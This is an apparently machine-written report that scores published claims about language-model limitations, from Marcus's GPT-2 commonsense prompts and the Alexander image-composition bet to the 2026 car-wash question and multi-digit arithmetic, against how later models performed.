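# Claimed limitations of language models since GPT-2, scored against what later models did

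## What counts as a claimed limitation, and how the claims are scored

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. In a stage called pre-training, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to improve those predictions.

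Since 2019, researchers and critics have published specific claims that language models cannot do long multiplication, reason about causes, count the letters in a word, or show the kind of everyday common sense that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested in GPT-2. If a claim came with a test, researchers can give later models the same test to see whether the claim still holds.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and scale

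OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could answer some questions, translate a little and summarise without being trained for these tasks, though specialised systems did all three better. OpenAI also listed the model's weaknesses, which were repetitive text, abrupt changes of subject, and stories in which fires burned under water.

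GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that it had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) puts GPT-3's training text at 570 gigabytes, compared with 40 for GPT-2. The 570 gigabytes include only the web pages that OpenAI filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on books, Wikipedia and an expanded version of GPT-2's web collection.

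Here, scale means more parameters, more training data and more computation in pre-training, with the method otherwise unchanged. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 nearly fits this definition. OpenAI kept GPT-2's design except for how some layers connect distant words, but it also changed the mixture of training text.

Brown and colleagues also made "few-shot" prompts standard. In these, the user places worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before the question. A "zero-shot" prompt contains only an instruction. Neither type of prompt changes the model's parameters.

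### What aids add

A model's score can also rise without any increase in scale. A simple way to achieve this is chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so intermediate results stay available. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before the answers of one OpenAI model. With the same parameters, the model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

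Reasoning training builds this habit into the model through reinforcement learning. The developer lets the model write long reasoning on problems with known answers, rewards the attempts that reach the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely.

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request, such as a sum or a short program, and other software runs it and puts the result in the model's text. A model with a calculator can therefore pass a multiplication test without getting better at multiplication itself, so it matters whether a model passed a test unaided. Unaided means that the model answered at once, with no written steps, no tools and no training for the task. An answer still counts as unaided if the prompt includes plain examples.

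### Narrow and strong claims

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about a railway timetable in March 2021, and the model answers 31 correctly. "This model fails this timetable test" is a narrow claim because it covers only one model and one test. "Programs that learn by predicting text will never read timetables reliably, however large they become" is a strong claim because it also covers models that nobody has built yet.

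The 31% score is enough to establish the narrow claim but not the strong one. The strong claim needs a further premise, usually an argument from principle or a trend.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that the language modelling task "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because its training data consist only of linguistic form. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman accepts the argument if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language. He adds that it then implies nothing about how well a model will do on text-only tasks. A timetable test would therefore neither support nor refute it.

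LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage after reading a paragraph of context. In 2020 a group of critics observed that doubling model size, to 17 billion parameters, had raised the best score by only 1.5 points. From that one doubling, which was weak evidence about much larger increases, they concluded that further expansion of hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted the remark and reported that GPT-3, about ten times larger again, scored 76.2% zero-shot, against a previous best of 68.0%.

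A failure may also come from the prompt. The same GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA when examples showed it that the task was to fill in a one-word blank. The original format had allowed other valid continuations. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that one model's score on MultiArith varied with the wording alone: 17.7% with no added phrase, 57.5% with "Let's think", 78.7% with Kojima's "Let's think step by step", and 82.0% with a longer phrase that an automated search found. A critic who stopped after the first prompt would have reported a severe limitation, accurate only for that prompt.

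*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), an essay in favour of scaling, repeats the maxim that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". The maxim is logically sound, but a defender can always suppose that a better prompt exists, and then no test would count against any model. A better prompt therefore counts here only once someone has published a result with it.

If a 2024 model correctly answers 95 of the 100 timetable questions, its score refutes the claim that such models can never pass this test, but does not show that the model can read timetables in general. The model may have seen those questions, or close copies, in its training text. It may also fail when the researcher swaps two columns or writes the times in another format.

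### The case that researchers understate models

Bowman, a researcher at New York University, collected examples of other authors stretching narrow claims about model limitations, a habit he calls underclaiming. His paper, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in May 2022, draws its examples from research on language processing, where he also finds plenty of hype.

His main example is a 2017 result by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They used a simple algorithm to alter passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, in ways that misled the best systems of the day but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 and 50 on the two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on those versions. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result to support a statement about "current deep learning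 systems", and other widely cited papers did much the same.

A second case concerns the delay between a model's release and its analysis. Bowman sampled ten papers on the analysis of pre-trained models from a 2021 conference and found a median delay of nearly three years. None of the papers examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. With such a delay, an analysis could miss large improvements. On one test of commonsense pronoun resolution, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, reached 96%.

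Bowman also warns about tests built from a model's mistakes. If a test includes only the questions a given model gets wrong, that model automatically scores zero, and similar models will score badly whatever their ability. He therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

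Bowman argues that researchers understate existing methods because they overcorrect for hype. One early reader of the paper agreed about the individual cases but disputed that explanation, arguing that academics in many fields do the same, including fields with no hype to resist. In the reader's view, authors with a new method benefit when the old one looks bad and the problem looks unsolved, and careless citation explains the remaining cases. Some of Bowman's own examples fit this account better than his. One paper that cited Jia and Liang went on to present a new system meant to fix the problem, so dampening expectations was probably not the motive.

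Bowman largely conceded the point. He replied that an earlier draft had covered such motives and that he had chosen the kinder framing partly to keep the trust of the authors he was criticising. He added that a growing share of the field's papers analyse models without proposing a new method, so the incentive to disparage a rival applies less clearly to them. That incentive looks like the stronger explanation for papers that introduce a method, but neither side offered a count that would settle the matter for the rest. Both sides agree that old failures circulate without the date or the name of the model, and this matters more than the motive for the history of a claimed limitation.

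### Why "overcome by scale" is hard to establish

A later model may pass an old test because it is bigger, but often nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, training computation, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers make public, reports an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data and training computation among the most opaque subjects. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size.

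Even if a model's size were published, it would not show what caused a gain, because developers change several things at once. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, a gap of 35 points. According to OpenAI's notes to the comparison, GPT-4's training text included part of the GSM8K training set, and GPT-4 answered with chain of thought, which the table does not list for GPT-3.5. Kojima had raised a different model's score on the same problems by 30 points by adding one sentence to the prompt. It is therefore unknown how much of the 35 points came from size.

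The cleanest evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and found that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Because the amount of text was fixed, this comparison isolates the effect of parameters and the computation that grows with them. *Pythia* (2023) is a public suite of models built for such comparisons. Its models span several orders of magnitude in size, share one architecture, and were trained on text in the same order.

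OpenAI also had a series of this kind for GPT-4. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The predictions were accurate except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The published charts give computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can see the trend but not how much computation each model used.

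Comparisons within a model family still depend on the prompt. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format raised the largest GPT-3 model's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. A researcher who tried only that format would have overstated the effect of size.

### The scoring rules

For each claimed limitation, this report cites a dated source, names the model that failed, and tracks later models on the original test rather than a later substitute. A later model clears the test if it reaches the human score published with the test, or 90% if there was none. These thresholds are this report's own convention, and different ones would change some results. For example, OpenAI's 2019 table gives the human score on LAMBADA as above 95%, so GPT-3's 86.4% in May 2020 does not clear the test, but it would have cleared an 85% threshold.

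The lag is the time from the publication of a claim to the first published result that shows a model passing its test. It can overstate how long a limitation lasted because, as Bowman observes, researchers tend to repeat successes on each new generation of models but not failures. A long lag may mean only that nobody reran the old test.

Four verdicts are possible:

- Dissolved by scale: a larger model clears the test unaided, with the method otherwise unchanged. Where the developer has not published the size, this verdict is an inference.
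- Dissolved with aids: later models clear the test, but only with chain of thought, reasoning training, tools or changed data.
- Partly dissolved: later models pass the original items and fail controlled variants, which keep the problem and change details such as names, numbers or wording.
- Persists: no published result clears the test.

Controlled variants matter because tests leak into training data. A significant minority of LAMBADA appeared in GPT-3's training data, although OpenAI found a negligible effect on the score. OpenAI accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results.

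Each case ends with a scoring record that gives the claim and its date, whether the claim was narrow or strong, the test, the first pass with aids, the first pass without aids, what still fails, and the verdict. The record lists the two passes separately to distinguish a model that can multiply from one that can use a calculator.

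## Everyday reasoning: Gary Marcus's test questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 on inferences that people make without effort, such as that keys left in a pub stay there when their owner goes home, or that two trophies plus one more make three. He published the results in The Gradient in January 2020, under the title *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*.

Marcus typed the beginning of a passage and let GPT-2 continue it. When he described two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" It gave the total for four plates with one cookie each as 24 cookies. It put keys left in a pub "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere", and wrote that a broken water bottle left behind six to eight drops of beer. These prompts were informal, unlike the systematic tests of arithmetic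 and causal reasoning that other researchers built.

GPT-2 did better on some questions about languages. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and matched Rome with Italian and Shanghai with Mandarin. Marcus then tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training text, and only one answer matched the place. GPT-2 gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg.

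Marcus granted that GPT-2 wrote fluent, mostly grammatical prose, kept to a topic and coped well with typing errors, but he complained that its answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that he had presented in December 2019. When he first raised the problem with numbers, Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said this was because nobody had trained the network specifically on numbers. Marcus answered with the prompts about places, objects and causes.

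Marcus explained GPT-2's failures by saying that it predicts words, while understanding a passage means keeping track of what has happened in it. He also treated GPT-2 as an experiment on an old philosophical question, whether intelligence can come from experience alone or needs some built-in knowledge. GPT-2 had very little built in and a great deal of text to learn from, and in his view it had failed. He called this "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". His prompts are enough to establish the narrow claim about GPT-2, but his advice to invest elsewhere depends on a stronger claim, which he hedged with the words "thus far".

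### The GPT-3 questions of August 2020

Marcus made the stronger claim openly after GPT-3 appeared. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published six of the model's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts.

In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had him wear a bathing suit to court, where a bailiff showed him in. Marcus and Davis concluded that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit", and that more data makes a model more fluent but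 not trustworthy.

Marcus and Davis published every prompt and answer in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they wrote the questions to be difficult and dropped every one that AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, answered reasonably. They discouraged anyone from using the remaining questions as a benchmark. Readers can't estimate from this set how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

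Summers-Stay ran most questions twice, once with the model always returning its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. For at least two of the six failures in the magazine, the other run had succeeded. In one of these successful runs, the diners took the table apart, and in the other, the cigarette used to stir some lemonade got stuck in the glass. GPT-3 could therefore produce a sensible continuation in both cases, but not reliably.

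Marcus and Davis anticipated this reply. They reported that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when they recast it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but they objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That objection is sound for someone who wants to rely on the answer, but it is weaker as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since some wordings bring it out.

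In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong user informally retested Marcus's GPT-2 questions on GPT-3 with better wording. The prompt set up a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom it described as answering "clearly and correctly". The user reported that GPT-3 handled all the questions well. GPT-3 was close to being a larger GPT-2, so this is the nearest thing to a test of scale on Marcus's first set. However, only one person judged the answers, and that person changed some details of the questions, such as using two plates of cookies instead of four.

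### Alexander's retest and its grading

In June 2022, Scott Alexander reran both sets of failures on the newest version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, he judged that the new model got between five and seven right, depending on strictness. Its correct answers included three trophies, four cookies, and Greek as the language of people from Mykonos. It still got the location of the keys wrong, this time placing them in a purse, and its answer still had the broken bottle holding a third of a litre of water. Of the six GPT-3 failures, Alexander counted 4.5 as fixed. He also tried a similar question alongside each original to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the model, and found no sign that it had.

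Alexander concluded that each failure Marcus found "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model". The retest only weakly supports this. Alexander was the only grader, and he was defending his own prediction. He used 15 items and gave half credit for the bathing suit. When the model failed on the keys and on Trenton, New Jersey (it answered Spanish, as GPT-2 had), he argued that Marcus had phrased the questions badly, and got better answers by rewording them. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to follow instructions, so any improvement could have come from that training as well as from size.

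Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 of their own questions on the same generation of model and graded the answers strictly. The run included Alexander's six. Alexander graded a separate run, so the answers differ a little.

| Question | Alexander's grade | Davis and Marcus's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Right | Flawed |
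| Table wider than the doorway | Right | Success |
| Lawyer with a clean bathing suit | Half credit | Failure |
| Choosing a present for Jack | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Right | Success |

The two sides nearly agree on these six questions, but on the full set Davis and Marcus counted 50% successes in 2022, up from 45% in 2020, and found that some answers had become worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Alexander could not have found such a case, because he tested only questions that the old model had failed.

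Marcus and Davis's own percentages also need to be read with care, because most questions count twice in the 2020 total and once in the 2022 total, and the grading was severe. One answer about soup without a spoon counted as a failure only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. Even so, they accepted that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic. Neither side used outside graders. *Reports on Informal Experiments*, Davis's list of his work up to July 2025, includes no rerun of the full question set after June 2022.

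### What Marcus and Alexander disagreed about

Marcus replied to Alexander within a day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. He denied that this mattered much, because he was interested in whether the general kinds of failure recurred, not whether a model still failed on the exact sentences he and Davis had typed. He argued that a model without a working understanding of the physical and social world would keep making the same kinds of mistakes, and that a larger model would just need a longer or stranger prompt to reveal them. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside could rule out that it contained the published questions.

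Marcus argued against pure scaling. He expected systems that combined a language model with explicit symbolic reasoning to do better, and he praised one such hybrid. He offered Alexander a bet that if GPT-4 had "basically the same architecture but with more data", he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He also reported a failure with chain of thought. Davis had told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added Kojima's step-by-step phrase. The model wrote that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and answered nine months.

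Alexander answered Marcus in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He declined the bet because he also expected GPT-4 to fail in many places, but he disagreed with Marcus's inference that present failures would be permanent. GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2 and better. If each generation answers more questions than the one before, Marcus needs to explain why the improvement should stop short of human level, and Alexander thought he had not.

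Alexander also doubted that a model of the world is a separate faculty that a system has or lacks. He put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would say that a five-year-old lacks one. He suggested that such reasoning develops gradually out of simpler pattern recognition, though he put the odds of this at close to 50-50. He also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical questions.

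The psychologist Steven Pinker took a third position in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and added that even if it did, this would not show that human language works like a GPT.

In 2022, both men expected later models to get the published examples right but fail in new ways. They disagreed about whether scale alone would ever end the failures. That question has become hard to settle because developers added instruction training and reasoning training while also making models larger. Later successes therefore do not refute Marcus's claim about scaling alone, and later failures are evidence against these training methods as well as scaling.

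### The bet on image composition

The exchange had begun over images from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. In June 2022 it could draw the things a prompt named but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. This is a failure of compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. Alexander predicted that somewhat better models would fix it. A reader called Vitor thought the problem was fundamental, and the two bet $100.

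The terms named five prompts:

- stained glass of a woman in a library; on her shoulder sits a raven that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

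On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

Alexander declared victory three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not allow images of people, so he had used robots instead. After readers objected, Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, had ten raters judge the images. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, in which some saw a globe instead of a bell, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim.

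*My Bet* had described a future in which a much larger but otherwise similar "DALL-E-3" solved all of these problems. When Surge AI's team tested the real DALL-E 3 in January 2024, it met two of the five prompts. Alexander reported the later results in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He scored Google's Imagen 3 at three out of five in December 2024, without an outside judge. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o met all five on the first try. The writer Gwern, whom both parties had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

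Models took three years to get all five prompts right. This is weak evidence that scale was the cause, because more than size changed between DALL-E 2, an image generator, and ChatGPT 4o, a chat model that also produces images. Alexander himself reported that 4o still got a harder prompt wrong, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven carrying a key.

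In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but rejected the conclusion Alexander drew from it. Alexander had written that he bet on AI coming to "master image compositionality". Marcus argued that success on five sentences didn't show such a general ability, especially since the sentences had been public for three years and developers could have trained on them. He asked 4o for an image of a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. It failed all four attempts, once giving the bear two heads. He predicted that people would still find such failures easily at the end of 2027, and attributed this to limits built into large language models.

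Marcus is right that five prompts are too few to show mastery. His own examples are also weak evidence, because he searched until he found prompts that failed, and that method will eventually find some whenever the failure rate is above zero. He did accept that 4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2.

### LeCun's table

LeCun had played down Marcus's number questions in 2019, but in 2022 he himself claimed that a model trained on text would not learn that pushing a table also moves an object standing on it.

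Yann LeCun's reasoning differs from Marcus's. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that babies learn a great deal about the physical world in their first months, mostly by watching, and suggested that this may be the basis of common sense. For example, a driver beside a cliff knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards the edge ends badly. LeCun thought that learning by filling in gaps was the best approach available, and noted how well it had worked for language. But he objected to the training material and wanted machines to learn from video, which nobody yet knew how to do well.

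The table example is an argument about what text contains, and it did not include a score for any model. There is therefore no test to track across later models and no agreed date on which a model first passed. A right answer from a current chatbot would not settle the argument either, because developers now train many of these models on images as well as text.

GPT-3, which was trained on text, provides indirect evidence against Marcus's view. In the 2022 rerun by Davis and Marcus, the model correctly answered that a baker must lift a sack of potatoes off a bag of flour to reach the flour, and that a table too wide for a doorway should go through sideways. Training on text can evidently teach a model some facts about how objects rest on and obstruct one another. The same model failed all four questions about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse.

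LeCun has since made the claim in a broader form. Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World* as saying, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text." According to the show notes for *EP20*, a December 2025 podcast episode, he dismissed the plan of reaching superintelligence by further training language models as "never going to work". Neither statement names a task that a later model could pass or fail.

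### The car-wash question of 2026

A new everyday question spread in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user named Kevin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, gave the question to 53 models through the software company Opper. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its reasoning. According to the tester's Hacker News post, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* by felix089, 11 models answered correctly on a single run, and only five did so consistently over ten runs each. GPT-5 was right seven times in ten, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time, much as a newer version did worse with the frogs in 2022. Claude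 Sonnet 4.5 was also wrong every time. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving.

Small changes in wording made a large difference, as they had in 2020. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, the question offered a choice between walking and taking "my car", and all six models, including GPT-5.4, answered correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a structured reasoning prompt called STAR. The model was right in 100 of 100 trials when STAR was used alone. When STAR was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other.

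*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines why models fail here. The study placed the car wash 100 metres away, phrased the question six ways, and measured how strongly seven models preferred each answer. Six of the models preferred walking in every phrasing, with average odds from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. The preference did not change steadily with model size. The study then varied the distance and tested the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a sensible answer.

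If a model treated having the car there as a requirement, distance would not affect its answer about the car wash. In all seven models, distance mattered in almost the same way as it did for the coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, as if it were one more factor to weigh. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that got the car wash right in all six phrasings, so a correct answer to the original question is poor evidence that a model has grasped the requirement.

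Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions on the same pattern. Each contains an unstated impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, along with numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passes only if it points out the impossibility and declines to plan around it. In July 2026 the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. In the Claude Opus and GPT lines, the newer model did better, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 14.4%, compared with 23.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1.

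Wu and colleagues kept only questions that had made a strong model fail, and they state that the benchmark does not estimate how often such errors happen in everyday use. Marcus and Davis selected questions in a similar way with AI Dungeon, and Bowman's caution about tests built from a model's mistakes applies here. Wu and colleagues' follow-up is more informative than the scores. Failing models could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the misleading task. Some had identified the problem in their first answer but carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86.2% of the cases where it identified the trap. Adding an instruction to the prompt closed much of the gap.

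These results partly support both sides of the 2022 dispute. The knowledge is usually in the model, as Alexander's rewordings had suggested, so the failures are poor evidence that language models can't learn such facts. But whether the model uses the knowledge still depends on phrasing that the user has no reason to think about, which is the unreliability Marcus described in 2020. Marcus's point matters more for predicting whether a model can be trusted with an ordinary request.

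### Scoring record

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2020: GPT-2 fails everyday prompts (narrow) | Marcus's published prompts | None recorded | Original GPT-3, in one user's informal report with reworded questions | With the original wording, two to four of nine in June 2022 | Dissolved by scale, provisionally |
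| Marcus and Davis, August 2020: GPT-3 fails everyday prompts (narrow), and more data will not make such models trustworthy (strong) | Six published failures, from about 80 questions | None found | None found; best results 4.5 of 6 and 50% of 80, June 2022 | Unknown for current models | Persists, for want of a later rerun |
| LeCun, 2022: text-trained models will not learn that an object moves with its table (strong) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not scored |
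| Vitor, June 2022: image models cannot compose a scene without a real model of the world (strong) | Five prompts, three to be met | None recorded | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025, five of five; lag three years | Marcus's five characters on a stage; Alexander's fox | Partly dissolved |
| Kevin, February 2026: four chatbots fail the car-wash question (narrow) | One question | Five of 53 models, with written reasoning, by April 2026 | Not established | Similar traps: best score 54.8%, July 2026 | Partly dissolved |

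## Arithmetic: sums and long multiplication

Arithmetic avoids two problems that made Marcus's questions hard to score. Each sum has one right answer, so graders cannot disagree about it, and researchers can generate as many new sums as they need. Numbers below 10,000 form 100 million possible pairs, few of which will have appeared in a model's training text. Word problems also require the model to work out which sum to do, so the next section, on mathematics, covers them.

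### Small sums in GPT-2 and GPT-3

In a 2020 paper, Bender and Koller argued that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. For an appendix on sums, they typed "Three plus five equals" into a public website that ran a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about half the size of the largest, and recorded the first five continuations. Four gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only from text. Five wrong answers out of five support the narrow claim about GPT-2 fairly well. The stronger claim about any pure language model rests on their argument about meaning.

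GPT-3's results contradicted the strong claim in the same year. Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each and counted only exact answers as correct. The table gives the largest model's rounded scores, with and without worked examples in the prompt, from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

| Test | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 100% |
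| Two-digit subtraction | 58% | 99% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 80% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48% | 94% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 26% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 8% | 27% |
| Five-digit addition | 1% | 9% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 1% | 10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 20% | 29% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 10% | 21% |

The two-digit test used random numbers from 0 to 99, so about 20 of its 2,000 problems would have added two single-digit numbers, like "three plus five". GPT-3 got all 2,000 right. This doesn't affect their argument about meaning, but their appendix's prediction about answers was wrong.

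Model size made a large difference. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only half the time, and problems in every other test less than 10% of the time. It was trained on the same amount of text as the full-size model, so the full-size model's better results came from its size. Among the arithmetic claims, this is the clearest evidence that scale helps, although it compares only a few sizes.

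OpenAI also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums. It searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of them, along with two of the 2,000 subtractions. Wrong answers often came from a failure to carry the 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall. The search would have missed sums in other formats, such as columns in a table, but it makes simple lookup an unlikely explanation for the three-digit scores.

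### How often a number occurs in the training text

A model may do better on sums with familiar numbers, even if it has never seen those particular sums. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on models from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its training text. The largest was GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters.

The model had to multiply or add a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. The performance gap is its accuracy on problems whose first number is among the tenth most common in the training text, minus its accuracy on problems whose first number is among the rarest tenth. A model that had learned the arithmetic procedure should have a gap near zero.

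With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. With 16 examples, the multiplication gap was still 73.3 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training data. Accuracy on 24 and 23, which are about equally hard for a person, differed by more than 20 points.

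Some of the gap may arise because common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 37 with any method. GPT-J-6B also converted decades to years almost perfectly, with only a small gap, so it had probably learned a general rule where the rule was simple, in this case adding a zero. Still, the result casts doubt on any two-digit multiplication score that ignores the training text. GPT-3's 29% was such a score, because OpenAI did not publish the text.

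### Longer sums

Addition is easier than multiplication because each digit of the answer depends on one column of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 from the right. The hard part is a carry that sets off other carries, as in 4,999 plus 1. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition and tracked its error on each digit. The model learned the units digit, which needs no carry, much faster than the others, and its error on chains of carries fluctuated the most.

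After GPT-3 scored low on four- and five-digit addition, *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) reported that models trained on numbers of some lengths could not add numbers of other lengths. The paper described this as apparently "a problem that neither larger models, more compute, nor more data can solve".

Two later experiments changed the method but not the model size. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a GPT-2 model fine-tuned (trained further on one task) on numbers split into their digits. It did well on four- and five-digit sums, where the far larger GPT-3 did poorly. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) reports tests on sums of up to 30 digits after training on sums of one to five digits. One model, DeBERTa, reached nearly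 100% accuracy on the lengths in its training data and 0% on longer ones. A method called "tutor", which demonstrates every small step of the procedure to the model, kept 100% accuracy at every length tested. The 2021 claim therefore still holds for size and data, but a different way of training overcame the failure.

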